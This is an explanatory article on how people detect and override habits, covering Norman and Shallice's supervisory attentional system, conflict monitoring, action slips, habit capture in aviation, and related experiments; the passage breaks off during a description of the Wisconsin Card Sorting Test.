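# Supervisory attention and conflict monitoring: how people detect that a habit should be overridden

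## What does it mean to override a habit?

People do most things by habit, but sometimes stop themselves to do something else. Cognitive psychologists use two ideas, supervisory attention and conflict monitoring, to explain how. In the model Donald Norman and Tim Shallice published in 1986, a supervisory attentional system (SAS) biases an otherwise automatic competition among well-learned actions. *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (Botvinick, Braver and colleagues, 2001) proposed that the brain measures conflict (the simultaneous activation of incompatible responses or representations) and uses the result to adjust its control over what the person does.

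It is hard to measure how much of life runs on habit, and the available figures rely on self-reports. In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) asked 105 people in the UK and Australia, six times a day for a week, what they were doing at that moment. Participants reported that habit had started 65% of the behaviours and had helped them carry out 88%. But 76% of the behaviours also matched what the person intended, so most of the time there was no need to override a habit.

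### A professor and a closed door

Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, borrow the example of a professor who walks to his office building, perhaps thinking about his research, and tries to go in through the doorway he has used for years. He knows that renovation work has recently closed it. When he realises his mistake, he turns and heads for an entrance that is still open.

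His walk to the old door is a habit, a well-practised response that a familiar situation triggers with little or no deliberation. People acquire habits by repeating a rewarded action in a stable setting, until the setting alone brings the action to mind. Psychologists disagree about exactly what the word should cover. Gardner, Rebar and colleagues (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used*, found it used for the behaviour itself, its automatic quality, a tendency to act, and the link in memory between cue and behaviour. They prefer to define habit as a process in which a cue triggers an impulse, which leads to action only if no stronger impulse competes with it. Someone who habitually checks their phone at every notification, and is trying to stop, still gets the impulse. Whether they reach for the phone depends on how strongly they intend, at that moment, to leave it alone. Wood and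 colleagues define habit differently but agree that a habitual response can come to mind without the person having to perform it.

Researchers also disagree about whether habits need goals. Some hold that goals drive all action, so that the professor went to the old door because a leftover goal of using it was stronger than his new one. Wood and colleagues object that nobody could refute this, since a defender can always suggest another hidden goal. They also cite a 1985 experiment in which Anthony Dickinson found that rats trained for a long time to press a lever for food kept pressing after the food had lost its value. Gardner and colleagues note, however, that this kind of persistence does not reliably appear in human behaviour outside the laboratory. The dispute matters less for the question of override, because on either account the professor has a strong tendency to go to the wrong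 door and a weaker one that fits what he knows. A theory has to explain how the weaker one can prevail.

Psychologists call the strong tendency a prepotent response, which is the response that a stimulus evokes most strongly, whether or not it is the right one. Habits produce prepotent responses, but a few minutes of a laboratory task can too. In one experiment that Botvinick and colleagues describe, participants watched letters appear one at a time and pressed a button for every letter except X. They had no prior habit of pressing a button when they saw a letter, but pressing became the prepotent response because most of the letters were not X. Participants then had to hold back that response when an X appeared.

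To override a habit is to perform a weaker, intended response in place of the prepotent one, as the professor does when he turns towards the open entrance. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex* (Vriens, Vassena and colleagues, 2025) gives a very similar example, that of changing the route to work because of roadworks. The processes that make overriding possible are called cognitive control, and they bias thought and action towards the current task. In most of these theories, control adds weight to the weaker response until it can compete with the habit, rather than deleting the habit or issuing a command in its place.

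### Noticing, choosing and carrying out

When people say that the professor "controlled himself", they treat three separate steps as one. He had to notice that his usual route did not fit the situation, choose another entrance, and walk there. He knew about the renovation before he set out, but this knowledge did not affect where he walked until he got to the barrier. In overriding a habit, noticing means that what a person knows starts to affect what they are doing.

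Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers (2014), in *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change*, make a similar division into signal detection, action selection and action execution. They describe detection and selection as races. Evidence for a signal builds up over time, and the person detects the signal when the evidence reaches a threshold. Evidence for each possible action then builds up in the same way, and the person performs the action that reaches its threshold first. In their example, a person looking at a packet of crisps and a carrot eats the carrot if "eat the carrot" reaches its threshold first. Cognitive control can bias such a race, for instance by starting one option closer to its threshold.

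Each step can fail separately. A person may miss the signal or mistake it for another, choose the wrong response, or choose the right one and carry it out badly. Researchers can easily blame the wrong step when they interpret results from the stop-signal task. Participants in this task respond as fast as they can to a stimulus, but on a minority of trials an extra signal, such as a tone, tells them to withhold the response. Researchers use the results to estimate how long stopping takes, and many have treated a long time as a sign of weak inhibition. Verbruggen and colleagues point out that this time also includes detecting the tone and selecting the response of stopping, so someone who seems poor at self-restraint may have been slow to hear the tone. Noticing the signal late does not always prevent stopping, because people can still cancel a movement after it has produced electrical activity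 in their muscles.

*The expected value of control* (Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen, 2013) divides the process differently, into monitoring, specification and regulation. Monitoring gathers information about how things are going, specification settles what task to pursue and how intensively, and regulation puts that decision into effect. Monitoring corresponds fairly well to noticing, and specification to choosing. Regulation, however, changes how the brain processes information, for example by making it more sensitive to colour, and so differs from carrying out the action, which comes afterwards.

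People can also sense that a response was difficult without having seen what made it difficult. Questienne, van Dijck and Gevers (2021), in *The Role of Subjective Experiences in Conflict Tasks*, review experiments in which participants responded to a visible arrow after another arrow had flashed up too briefly for most of them to see. The experimenters then asked whether the two arrows had pointed the same way, and told participants to base their answers on slowness, a tendency to err or a vague feeling that something was off. The participants did better than chance.

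### The Stroop and flanker tasks

Waiting for people to fail to override a habit in everyday life is slow, so most experiments on override use short tasks in which a stimulus evokes one response and the instructions require another.

The best-known task that requires people to override a habit is the Stroop task, which takes its name from *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions* (Stroop, 1935). Participants see colour words in coloured ink and must name the ink while ignoring the word. The word BLUE in blue ink is a congruent trial, because the word and the ink suggest the same answer. BLUE in red ink is an incongruent trial, because the right answer is "red" but the word suggests "blue". People are slower and make more mistakes on incongruent trials.

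Stroop timed whole sheets of items with a stopwatch. His 100 students took an average of 63.3 seconds to name the colours of 100 solid squares and 110.3 seconds to name the ink colours of 100 conflicting words, an increase of 74%. Another 70 students read the words aloud and ignored the ink. Conflicting ink slowed them by only 2.3 seconds per 100 words compared with black ink, a difference too small to be reliable. Reading is treated as the prepotent response because words interfere with naming colours far more than colours interfere with reading words. This fits Shenhav and colleagues' observation that people who see a conflicting word without any instructions invariably read it. Override still improves with practice. When Stroop had a smaller group name the inks of conflicting words day after day, their times fell by about a third.

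In the flanker task, participants respond to the letter in the middle of a row and ignore its neighbours, the flankers. In a version described by Questienne and colleagues, participants press the left key for S or M and the right key for P or H. The row SSMSS is congruent because the flankers and the central letter are assigned to the same key, even though they look different. The row SSPSS is incongruent because the central P is assigned to the right key and the flankers to the left. Participants reported a stronger urge to make a mistake on rows like SSPSS than on rows like SSMSS. Both kinds of row contain a visible mismatch, so the extra urge may come from competition between the two keys. However, participants could also see which kind of row it was and may simply have based their ratings on that.

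The flanker task involves no habit in the everyday sense. Participants learn the link between S and the left key during the experiment, and the flankers interfere because people cannot avoid processing letters that close to the target. The Stroop task does involve a real habit, reading. But both tasks differ from the professor's walk. On an incongruent trial, the two sources of competing responses are in view together, and the experimenter has just explained which of them counts. The professor saw only familiar cues on his way to the building until he reached the barrier.

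### Brain regions and methods

Two parts of the frontal lobes come up constantly in this research, the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) and the lateral prefrontal cortex. The ACC lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, where the two halves of the brain face each other. It sits just above the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the halves, and curves around its front end. Most findings on habits and conflict concern the dorsal ACC, its upper part. The lateral prefrontal cortex is on the outer side of the frontal lobes, in front of the areas that control movement. Shenhav and colleagues propose that the dorsal ACC handles monitoring and specification, while the lateral prefrontal cortex and structures connected with it handle regulation. This proposal is contested. Vriens and colleagues find no consensus on what the dorsal ACC does, and mention that it has been nicknamed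 a Rorschach test for neuroscientists.

Part of the difficulty is that each method of studying the region misses something. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow and oxygen use, which indirectly reflect nerve cell activity. According to *Integrating fMRI spatial network dynamics and EEG spectral power* (2025), it can locate activity to within one to three millimetres but can time it only to within one to three seconds. In that time, a participant in a Stroop experiment may have read the word, hesitated and answered. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, can distinguish events a few milliseconds apart but gives only a rough idea of where in the brain they come from.

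The error-related negativity (ERN) illustrates how EEG is better at timing brain activity than at locating it. This brain potential appears when people make mistakes in fast tasks. It peaks about a tenth of a second after the error begins, far too soon for fMRI to separate it from the error itself. One analysis that Botvinick and colleagues cite traced its source to the ACC but could not rule out a neighbouring area involved in movement.

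Neither fMRI nor EEG alone can show that override depends on a region, because a region may be active whenever people override a response without contributing to the override. Studies of patients with brain damage, or lesions, address this gap. If damage to a region makes people worse at overriding, the damage is sufficient to cause the problem. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* (2023) cautions that it is not necessarily the only possible cause, because damage elsewhere might have the same effect. Normal performance after damage is also hard to interpret, since other regions may have taken over the damaged region's function.

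### The regress

Suppose the professor has a supervisor in his head that overrides his habits when they do not fit the situation. If it intervened all the time, all his acts would be deliberate and he would have no habits left. So it must intervene only at some moments, and something must determine which ones. Adding a second supervisor to watch for those moments would not solve the problem, because something would also have to determine when the second one intervenes.

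Psychologists and philosophers know this as the homunculus problem, after the "little man" in the head. *The equilibrium point hypothesis revisited* (2026), a paper about the control of movement, explains that a theory with this fault brings in an inner agent who already has the abilities that needed explaining, which only puts off the explanation. Botvinick and colleagues made the same complaint about theories of cognitive control, which described in some detail what control does once it is active but offered little on what activates it. That left a homunculus that "just knows" when to intercede. Botvinick's group counted Norman and Shallice's model among the incomplete ones, because it has the SAS intervene when routine selection is inadequate but does not state explicitly which events trigger the intervention.

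Botvinick and colleagues point out that the word interferes most on the first trial or two of a block of Stroop trials, as if control had yet to build up. It interferes less when incongruent trials are common than when they are rare. After an error, people tend to slow down and become more accurate. As they practise a difficult task, they need less control, and it recedes. In all these cases control changes with the person's own performance, so whatever exerts control must receive information about that performance.

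Many psychologists have tried breaking the supervisor into parts, which is a reasonable start, but Verbruggen and colleagues are sceptical of the results. A theory that replaces one all-purpose executive with separate units for "response inhibition" and "updating" may only replace one homunculus with several smaller ones, unless it also explains how each unit works.

To stop the regress, a theory of override needs a quantity that arises during ordinary processing and that a simple mechanism can measure without already having the right answer. A thermostat works this way. It turns on the heating when a strip of metal bends, without a second thermostat to detect that the room is cold. Botvinick and colleagues propose that the quantity is conflict. It is easy to see where conflict might come from at the barrier, where the old route is blocked and another entrance is in sight. It is much less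 obvious what there was to measure a minute earlier, when the professor knew the door was closed but was still walking towards it.

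## Why do people do the usual thing when they meant to do something else?

Donald Norman no longer had to think about the route home from his university, so he could talk to a passenger or listen to the radio as he drove. In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), he describes what can happen when he wants to go to the fish store instead. The two routes are almost the same, so he only has to remember to leave his usual route at one place. If the plan to turn off is not active enough in his mind when he gets there, he drives past and ends up at home.

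An action slip is an action the person did not intend. This one is a capture error, in which a more practised sequence replaces a similar intended one. The professor who walked to the closed door made the same kind of error. Both men had the knowledge they needed and had not changed their minds. Mylopoulos (2021), in *Oops! I Did it Again*, contrasts slips with cases such as someone who means to take out the rubbish after dinner but is tempted by the couch and decides to do it tomorrow.

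### Norman's classification

Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 from his own collection and the rest from sources such as official accident reports and the psychologist James Reason's studies of everyday errors. He explained them in terms of schemas, stored units of knowledge that each control a practised action or step. In his example, deciding to drive home activates a general schema for the trip, which activates further schemas for braking, avoiding obstacles and following the route. Each schema has a level of activation, which represents how ready it is to take effect, and a set of conditions that trigger it, such as arriving at a certain junction. A highly active schema can take effect even when the situation only roughly matches its conditions. Norman thought that many slips would be impossible if the match had to be exact.

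An action can go wrong in three ways. People may form a faulty intention, for example by misjudging the situation. They may form the right intention, but the wrong schemas become active or the right ones lose activation. Or the right schemas may be active but take effect at the wrong time, or not at all. In one of Norman's examples, a runner who was counting steps planned to say "Good morning" to a woman on the path. When she said it first, the runner answered "Thirty-three."

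Capture errors come from faulty activation. Norman's classic example, taken from William James, is of absent-minded people who went to their bedrooms to dress for dinner, took off one garment after another and finally got into bed. Another person, who had recently been playing cards, was counting pages at a copying machine and went from "8, 9, 10" to "Jack, Queen, King". In both cases, the intended sequence and the familiar one begin the same way, and the person follows the familiar one when the two diverge.

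Norman distinguished these from data-driven errors, in which something in the surroundings prompts the wrong action. A man standing outside a room he had just assigned to a visitor meant to phone the department secretary to tell her the room number, but dialled the room number instead. He knew her phone number well, since it had been his own for four years. Norman also put the Stroop effect in this group, because the printed word prompts the wrong answer. So in his scheme, the Stroop task, the standard laboratory test of overriding a habit, produces a different kind of slip from going home without buying fish.

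In a mode error, a person misjudges the situation and does what would have been right if the judgement had been correct. The name comes from early text editors, which had one mode for typing text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, typing "edit" in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and the normal means of undoing the damage.

People can also forget what they intended while still carrying out the action. One of Norman's informants found himself staring into the refrigerator with no idea why he was there, even though he had not slipped into a more familiar routine.

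These categories overlap. Norman described someone who picked up a ringing office phone and bellowed "Come in" at it. He listed this as a mode error, but added that it could equally be a capture error. He attributed the fish-store slip to both a weak intention and a strong habit. He thought that most slips have several causes, and he described his classification as one of presumed sources. It is useful for listing the ways an action can fail, but a poor basis for counting how often each happens.

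### What people record in diaries

Much of the evidence on everyday slips comes from diaries in which people recorded their own. *Inducing Slips of Action* (Clark, 2007) describes two such studies by Reason. In the first, 35 volunteers recorded 433 incidents, or about 12 each. In the second, 63 volunteers also answered questions about what they had meant to do, their state of mind and their surroundings. They slipped most often during highly practised activities, which many said they had been doing largely automatically. Slips were most frequent just before noon and between five and seven o'clock. Reason linked this to how active people were at those times, so it may only mean that people have more chances to slip when they are doing more.

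Jónsdóttir and colleagues repeated Reason's study with 189 healthy volunteers in *A diary study of action slips in healthy individuals* (2007). The volunteers recorded an average of 6.4 slips in a week, but the number varied widely between people (standard deviation 4.9). People who reported more slips scored slightly higher on a questionnaire about memory failures, but they did not feel more stressed.

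In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, Reason estimates that about 40% of absent-minded slips are "strong habit intrusions", which are intact, well-organised sequences that belong to an activity other than the intended one. The term covers much the same cases as Norman's capture errors.

Norman gave no percentages for his own collection of errors because he thought they would mislead, since people choose which errors to write down. He believed accurate frequencies would probably require video recordings of long stretches of behaviour. A small study in *Prospective Memory in Everyday Tasks* illustrates the problem. Holbrook and Dismukes asked eight people to record for a week when they remembered or forgot to do something they had planned. One participant reported forgetting to put the top back on a bottle of contact lens solution, but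 not the several times that week they had remembered.

A more serious gap is that people cannot record slips they did not notice. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, describes a 1962 hospital study in which an observer watched nine nurses give out medicines and counted 93 errors, such as missed or wrong doses, none of which the nurses noticed. The investigators estimated that about 51,000 such errors occurred in a year, compared with 36 that staff had reported. Not all of these were slips, and people catch more of their errors in some other tasks. Alexander also describes a 1984 experiment in which 16 people thought aloud while solving statistics problems. They detected 87% of their errors of execution, which resemble slips, but only 52% of their errors in choosing a method.

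Reason's 40% could therefore be too high or too low as a share of all slips. A drive that ends at the wrong place is hard to overlook, but someone who leaves out a step may never notice. The diaries are better evidence of the circumstances in which people notice their slips.

### When a habit takes over

Capture errors happen when two sequences have something in common and the person has practised one of them more. People in Reason's studies judged that the intruding activity was one they did often and had done recently, and that it shared locations, movements or objects with the intended one. Norman's trip to the fish store begins like his trip home, which he has made far more often. Wood and colleagues reanalysed data on action slips and found that habitual responses became active regardless of the person's goal. If so, the habit of taking the familiar route becomes active even when the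 driver doesn't want to go that way.

Reason lists several situations that make such slips likely. The person's goal may have changed, as with the fish store, or local conditions may have changed, as with the professor's door. People may also wander into a familiar room without much purpose and start doing what they usually do there, such as cleaning their teeth. Or the setting may resemble another one, as when someone leaving a library took out a wallet at the turnstile despite knowing there was nothing to pay.

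These slips can be fatal. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker into a low railway bridge, which sheared off the top deck and killed six people. He normally drove that route in a single-decker. He told the inquest that it "was not in my mind" that he was driving a double-decker.

Whether the familiar sequence takes over also depends on where the person's attention is. Norman argued that a skilled action largely runs by itself once it has started, except at "critical choice points". According to Clark, most of the slips in Reason's diaries happened where the person had to decide how to proceed. Psychologists also call these places attentional checkpoints, because a person must attend to the task there to continue correctly. One is the turning for the fish store, and another comes just after someone has put cream in their coffee. The right next step depends on whether they want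 sugar and whether they have already added it. They can't work out either from having just stirred in the cream, so they have to recall their goal and what they have done so far.

In a model by Freed and Remington, of NASA's Ames Research Center, a person fails to use the limited mental resources needed to retrieve a relevant fact from memory, and so relies on a default assumption. The default is wrong only when circumstances have changed. The model fits the professor's walk to the closed door.

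However, the idea of a checkpoint brings back the regress problem, because something has to make the person attend at the right moment, and a familiar junction does not draw attention. The failure may also begin before the choice point. In one coffee-making experiment, people made more errors after being interrupted in the middle of a step than after being interrupted just before a choice point.

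Diaries alone cannot establish that practice and inattention cause slips, because people who have just slipped may assume that they were not paying attention. Clark therefore tried to produce slips in the laboratory. Thirty students learned a sequence of hand movements by following arrows, and Clark then altered some of the sequences. The students made many slips, especially when Clark had changed the movement itself and not just the arrow's position. Those who slipped more also tended to report more attention failures in daily life and to do worse on the Sustained Attention to Response Task, in which people press a key for every digit except 3.

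Researchers disagree about what that last result means. Clark treats the task as a measure of inhibition, the ability to hold back a response. Mylopoulos argues that it mainly measures how well people sustain attention, and that lapses in attention explain habit intrusions better than weak inhibition does. She relies on a 1999 study that reduced the need for sustained attention, for instance by shortening the intervals between the 3s. Participants still had to hold back their usual response, but the task no longer distinguished well between people who reported many everyday slips and those who reported few. This is reasonable but not decisive evidence for her view, because pressing the key is less of a habit when 3s come more often, so the easier version may also have required less inhibition.

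### Habit capture in aviation

Airline pilots follow written procedures at almost every stage of a flight, so it is easier to tell when they have done the usual thing instead of what they intended. Researchers in this field call these errors habit capture. Alexander gives the example of a pilot who is used to flying with a flight engineer and turns around to give the engineer a task in an aircraft that has no flight engineer.

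Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes (2003), in *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, looked for memory failures in a random sample of 1,299 reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database of voluntary reports. They found 75, and Dismukes later explained in *Prospective Memory in Aviation and Everyday Settings* that 74 of these involved prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. In some, the pilots did a habitual task instead of the one they intended. These numbers don't measure how common such failures are in the air, because pilots who submit a report receive immunity from prosecution for the error and so have a reason to report errors that might get them into trouble.

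Dismukes gives an example of why even experts are vulnerable to this error. Suppose that crews leaving a certain runway are almost always told to turn left to a heading of 300 degrees when they reach 2,000 feet. One day the controller gives a crew 330 degrees instead. The crew has to remember the new heading through a busy part of the flight, then choose it over the usual one when the time comes to set it. Long experience makes that choice harder, because they have set 300 many times before and the cockpit and the preceding steps readily bring it to mind.

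Relying on habit can also cause errors when no rival action is involved. Dismukes describes a highly experienced airline captain who landed his private aeroplane without lowering the wheels. The captain concluded that he had come to lower them whenever he saw the runway pass under the wing. This time he approached the airport straight on, so the runway never passed under the wing and he never thought of the wheels. As in habit capture, he relied on a familiar cue instead of checking whether it was time to act, but he did not perform one routine in place of another.

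Even a thorough investigation may not reveal why someone slipped. On 28 June 2024, a Boeing 777 was accelerating along a runway at London Gatwick when an automated voice called "V1", the speed by which pilots must decide whether to stop. The co-pilot should have taken his hand off the thrust levers. Instead he pulled them back, as pilots do when they land or abandon a take-off. He said he had made an error, pushed the levers forward again and then decided to stop. The aircraft stopped before the end of the runway. In *Boeing 777-236, G-VIIT* (2025), the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch called this an action slip but found no obvious reason for it. The co-pilot had not recently changed seats or aircraft type, or practised abandoned take-offs in a simulator. The slip also does not look like a straightforward case of habit capture, because the usual response at that point in a take-off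 was the correct one.

### How people catch their slips

The co-pilot noticed his error almost as soon as he had made it. Norman argued that if people can start an action and then catch the error, the mind must have a monitor that is separate from the mechanism that selects and carries out the action. The monitor has to compare what the person expected with what happened, and it can detect a slip only if the two differ.

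Some trace of the intention must survive the slip, or the person would have nothing to compare the action with. A single monitor need not do all the comparing, and Norman did not believe that one could. A driver turning right on the way home moves one hand down and the other up. Nobody could tell from the hand movements alone whether they suit the intention to drive home, because a description of the movements has almost nothing in common with a description of the intention. Norman concluded that people need many feedback processes, each comparing intention and action at its own level of detail.

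Norman described a driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the wing mirror of a van but asked him to adjust the window. The passenger did not understand, and the driver repeated the request several times with the same wrong word. Norman suggested that the driver was checking whether he had pronounced "window" clearly, which he had, and not whether it was the word he meant.

In *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994), Abigail Sellen analysed nearly 600 slips and mistakes from a diary study and sorted the ways people detected them into three broad groups. People noticed something about the action, noticed its outcome, or found that they could not continue. Sometimes another person had to tell them. Alexander gives the proportions from a 1990 study by Sellen, in which 75 people reported their errors and how they had discovered them. The examples below come from Norman and from *Prospective issues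 for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005).

| How the person found out | Example | Share of reported errors |
|---|---|---|
| From the action itself | A typist knows that she has hit the wrong key without looking at the screen | 11.2% |
| From the outcome | Someone drinks orange juice from a coffee mug and notices only when she wants to pour coffee | 39.5% |
| From a physical obstacle | Someone cannot open a door because he is using the wrong key | 7.6% |
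| From another person | A listener queries the word "badminton" when the speaker means table tennis | 15.6% |
| By remembering a forgotten action (counted separately) | Someone sees a letter at home and remembers that she meant to post it | 26.2% |

These percentages cover only the errors that people discovered, not those that went unnoticed. They also combine slips with mistakes, in which the plan itself is wrong. Someone who correctly carries out a bad plan will find nothing wrong with the action and can learn of the error only from the result. People can catch a slip earlier, from the action itself, so the 11.2% figure probably understates how often they do.

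People also correct some errors before anyone could see them, so a diary would not include these. In fast choice tasks, participants often slightly contract the muscle for the wrong response and then give the right one. Blavier and colleagues cite studies in which this happened ten times as often as a full error.

Capture errors are harder to notice from the action itself, because the person is doing something familiar and doing it well. Following Sellen, Blavier and colleagues argue that someone who sets out to make coffee but makes tea can notice the error while making the tea only if their attention returns to the original intention. Otherwise the person has to wait for the outcome, and even then must perceive it, have an expectation to compare it with, and connect the surprise to what they did. Norman discovers his slip when he arrives home, and the professor discovers his at the barrier.

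Even when people notice a slip in time, they may not stop. Sellen and Norman (1992), in *The Psychology of Slips*, quote someone who planned to lock a door without putting the chain on, but who locked it and then put the chain on anyway, thinking throughout that this was not what they wanted to do. The person's monitoring had apparently detected the error, but the habitual action continued.

The driver on his way to the fish store would not have even that much warning. If he checked only his steering, speed and braking, he would find nothing wrong. His driving is an error only because he meant to go somewhere else, so he has to have the fish store in mind to catch the error before he misses the turning.

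## How does supervisory attention change which action is chosen?

In Norman's account of slips, the driver misses the turning for the fish store because his plan to turn off is not active enough when he gets there. Norman and Shallice's *Attention to Action* (1980) explains what makes a plan active enough and how attention can supply the activation it lacks. Norman wanted to explain slips, while Shallice, as Baddeley (2021) recalls in *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, wanted to explain the sometimes bizarre behaviour of people with frontal lobe damage. Because their model was unusual, they struggled to publish it in a journal, and the 1980 technical report came out as a book chapter only in 1986.

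In this model, attention influences action only by raising or lowering the activation of schemas. An automatic competition among the schemas then determines which one takes effect.

### From dormant to selected

A schema can be in one of three states. A dormant schema is stored in long-term memory and does not affect what the person is doing, like the schema for changing gear in someone who is reading in bed. An activated schema is ready for use and has an activation value. A selected schema has passed its activation threshold and controls movement or thought.

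Norman and Shallice call the schema for a whole activity, such as driving, a source schema. They call the schemas it activates component schemas. A component schema can also be the source schema for smaller parts of the activity. For example, the schema for turning is a component of driving and the source schema for braking and signalling.

This initial activation prepares a component schema but usually can't time it. A driver, for example, is ready to brake throughout a journey but should brake only at certain moments. The timing depends on the schema's trigger conditions, and the better the situation matches them, the more activation the schema gains. Other active schemas, attention and motivation also raise or lower its activation. Norman and Shallice treat motivation as a slow influence that favours a person's long-term goals.

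The threshold can differ between schemas, and Norman and Shallice suggest that it may fall as a person uses the schema more. Familiar surroundings already match a habit's trigger conditions closely, and a lower threshold would mean that the habit also needs less activation to take effect.

Once selected, a schema keeps control even if its activation drops. It stops when it reaches its goal, lacks something it needs, or is switched off. Norman and Shallice point out that stopping a movement is also an action, since other muscles have to halt the limb, so it must be selected too. This may be why the person who meant to leave the chain off the door put it on while thinking this was wrong. Noticing the error would not have stopped the movement unless a schema for stopping also passed its threshold.

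### Contention scheduling

Several schemas are usually active at once, and some can't run at the same time. Norman and Shallice illustrate this with a skilled typist typing the word "very". While the left index finger types the "v", the left middle finger is already moving towards the "e" and the right index finger towards the "y". But the "r" also needs the left index finger, which can't move towards it until it has typed the "v".

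Norman and Shallice call the process that selects among competing schemas contention scheduling. Schemas that need the same muscles or mental resources inhibit one another, while compatible schemas can run at the same time and may support each other. Inhibition magnifies differences in activation, so two incompatible schemas rarely pass their thresholds together. With practice, a task's schemas may use fewer shared resources and so interfere less with others. Norman and Shallice left open how strong the inhibition is, so their model does not predict which schema will win a close contest.

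One patient's errors fit the idea of competing schemas. *Role of Frontal Functions in Executing Routine Sequential Tasks* describes a man with damage to his left frontal lobe who carried out everyday tasks. He added no wrong steps when only the necessary objects were in front of him, but added a few when related objects were there too. Humphreys and Forde, who studied him, suggested that the extra objects had activated competing schemas. The effect is small and comes from one person, but it is hard to explain if he had simply forgotten how to do the tasks.

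### The fish store in numbers

The supervisory attentional system (SAS) monitors what the person is doing overall and raises the activation of some schemas or lowers that of others. Its capacity is limited. When it stops acting on a schema, the schema's activation returns to normal.

Norman and Shallice gave no figures, so these are invented. Suppose the activation threshold is 0.7. As the driver approaches the junction, "drive home" has an activation of 0.8, because he has gone that way hundreds of times and the road matches its trigger conditions well. "Turn for the fish store" has an activation of only 0.5. He intends to buy fish, but the junction looks the same as on any other evening. Without attention, only "drive home" passes the threshold, so he goes home.

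If he has the fish store in mind as he approaches, the SAS adds 0.4 to the weaker schema and brings it to 0.9. Both schemas are now above the 0.7 threshold, but the driver can't go straight on and turn off at the same time, so the schemas inhibit each other. The one at 0.9 starts ahead, and inhibition widens the gap until "drive home" falls below 0.7 and he turns off. The habit is unchanged, and "drive home" will be back at 0.8 the next evening.

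Now suppose a passenger starts telling him a story just before the junction. His attention lapses and adds only 0.1, which leaves "turn for the fish store" at 0.6, too low to override the habit.

| What attention does | "Drive home" | "Turn for the fish store" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.5 | He goes home |
| Adds 0.1 to the turning | 0.8 | 0.6 | He goes home |
| Adds 0.25 to the turning | 0.8 | 0.75 | He probably goes home |
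| Adds 0.4 to the turning | 0.8 | 0.9 | He turns off |
| Adds 0.25 to the turning and takes 0.2 from the habit | 0.6 | 0.75 | He turns off |

The table shows values before the schemas inhibit each other. With an extra 0.25, the intended schema passes the threshold but is still behind the habit, so a weak effort can fail even when the intention is strong enough to succeed without a competing habit. The last row shows why Norman and Shallice think people override a habit by strengthening the right schema and inhibiting the others. Inhibition alone would not get him to the fish store, because taking 0.2 from "drive home" would leave both schemas below the threshold.

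Norman and Shallice define will as the amount of activation or inhibition that the supervisory attentional system (SAS) has to supply. Lifting an arm takes almost none, which would explain why people can't tell by introspection whether they had to will it. Pricking one's own finger takes a lot, because knowing that it will hurt inhibits the schema for doing it. One of them had decided not to take another bite of a very rich dessert, but his attention lapsed briefly and he ate the cake. In the model, the SAS had been inhibiting the schema for taking a bite, and the schema's activation returned to normal as soon as the inhibition stopped.

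Norman and Shallice cite two findings to support the idea that attention influences actions only in this indirect way. In a 1978 experiment by McLean and Shulman, people who had prepared for a possible signal kept some of their bias towards it after their attention was drawn elsewhere. This is easier to explain if attention adds an influence that takes time to fade than if it switches a process on or off. The second finding comes from the Stroop task, where in their model the word is a trigger strong enough to outweigh attention. Neither finding rules out a mechanism that selects actions directly but imperfectly.

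### When people need supervision

Norman and Shallice list five kinds of situation in which contention scheduling alone is likely to lead to error:

- planning or making a decision, when no existing schema will achieve the goal
- troubleshooting, when an action already under way goes wrong unexpectedly
- carrying out a new or poorly learned sequence
- doing something dangerous or technically difficult, when a mistake would be costly
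- overcoming a strong habit or resisting temptation.

The trip to the fish store falls in the last category. The other categories need not involve a habit. For example, a learner driver needs supervisory attention to change gear because the schema for it is still a loose collection of parts, and attention has to raise the activation of each part separately.

The report's abstract distinguishes three modes of control. In automatic performance, a practised sequence runs without attention and often without awareness, as when someone brushes an insect off an arm. In contention scheduling without deliberate direction, people may be aware of what they are doing. For example, participants in a reaction-time experiment at first think about responding before each response, but after a few trials the stimulus triggers it. In deliberate conscious control, the SAS biases the competition. The difference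 between the first two modes is slight, and the report's summary lists only two modes, automatic and willed.

Deliberate control is slow, and it forces people to do things one at a time that they could otherwise do in parallel, because each schema has to wait for attention. It also makes people less sensitive to their surroundings. If attention adds 0.4 to a schema's activation, a change of 0.05 in how well the situation matches its trigger conditions will rarely affect the outcome, but such small changes may guide the hand in a skilled movement. Someone who supervised every step of a practised action would perform it slowly and jerkily.

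Studies of people doing two things at once fit this account. People respond more slowly to a signal that arrives as they start or finish a movement than to one that arrives halfway through. Norman and Shallice take this as evidence that people need attention mainly to begin and end actions. In a 1972 experiment, pianists played while doing a second task, and only the most competent one showed no interference. The others ran into difficult passages that called for techniques they had practised less.

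### One fault and two opposite symptoms

People with frontal lobe damage often perseverate, meaning they continue a response after it has stopped being appropriate. They can also be unusually distractible. Norman and Shallice argued that damage to the supervisory attentional system (SAS) would produce both problems, even though one involves too much persistence and the other too little.

Without the SAS, contention scheduling alone selects the action. If one schema has an activation of 0.8 and its nearest rival has 0.5, it will select the stronger one every time, and the person will perseverate. If three schemas are at 0.72, 0.71 and 0.70, a small change in the surroundings, such as a noise in the corridor or a pen on the table, can make a different one the most active and redirect what the person does.

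This explanation is simple, but it could fit almost any result. Unless researchers know beforehand which schemas are strong, they can attribute persistence to a dominant schema and distraction to schemas of similar strength. Norman and Shallice drew on the work of the Russian neuropsychologist Alexander Luria when they linked the SAS to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes. Tests of patients with prefrontal damage show how well the single-fault explanation has held up.

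### Card sorting

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person matches each card in a series to one of four others, which show a red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The person can sort by colour, shape or number. The examiner says only whether each choice is right or wrong. After a run of correct choices, the examiner changes the rule without warning. By then, sorting by the old rule has become the prepotent response.

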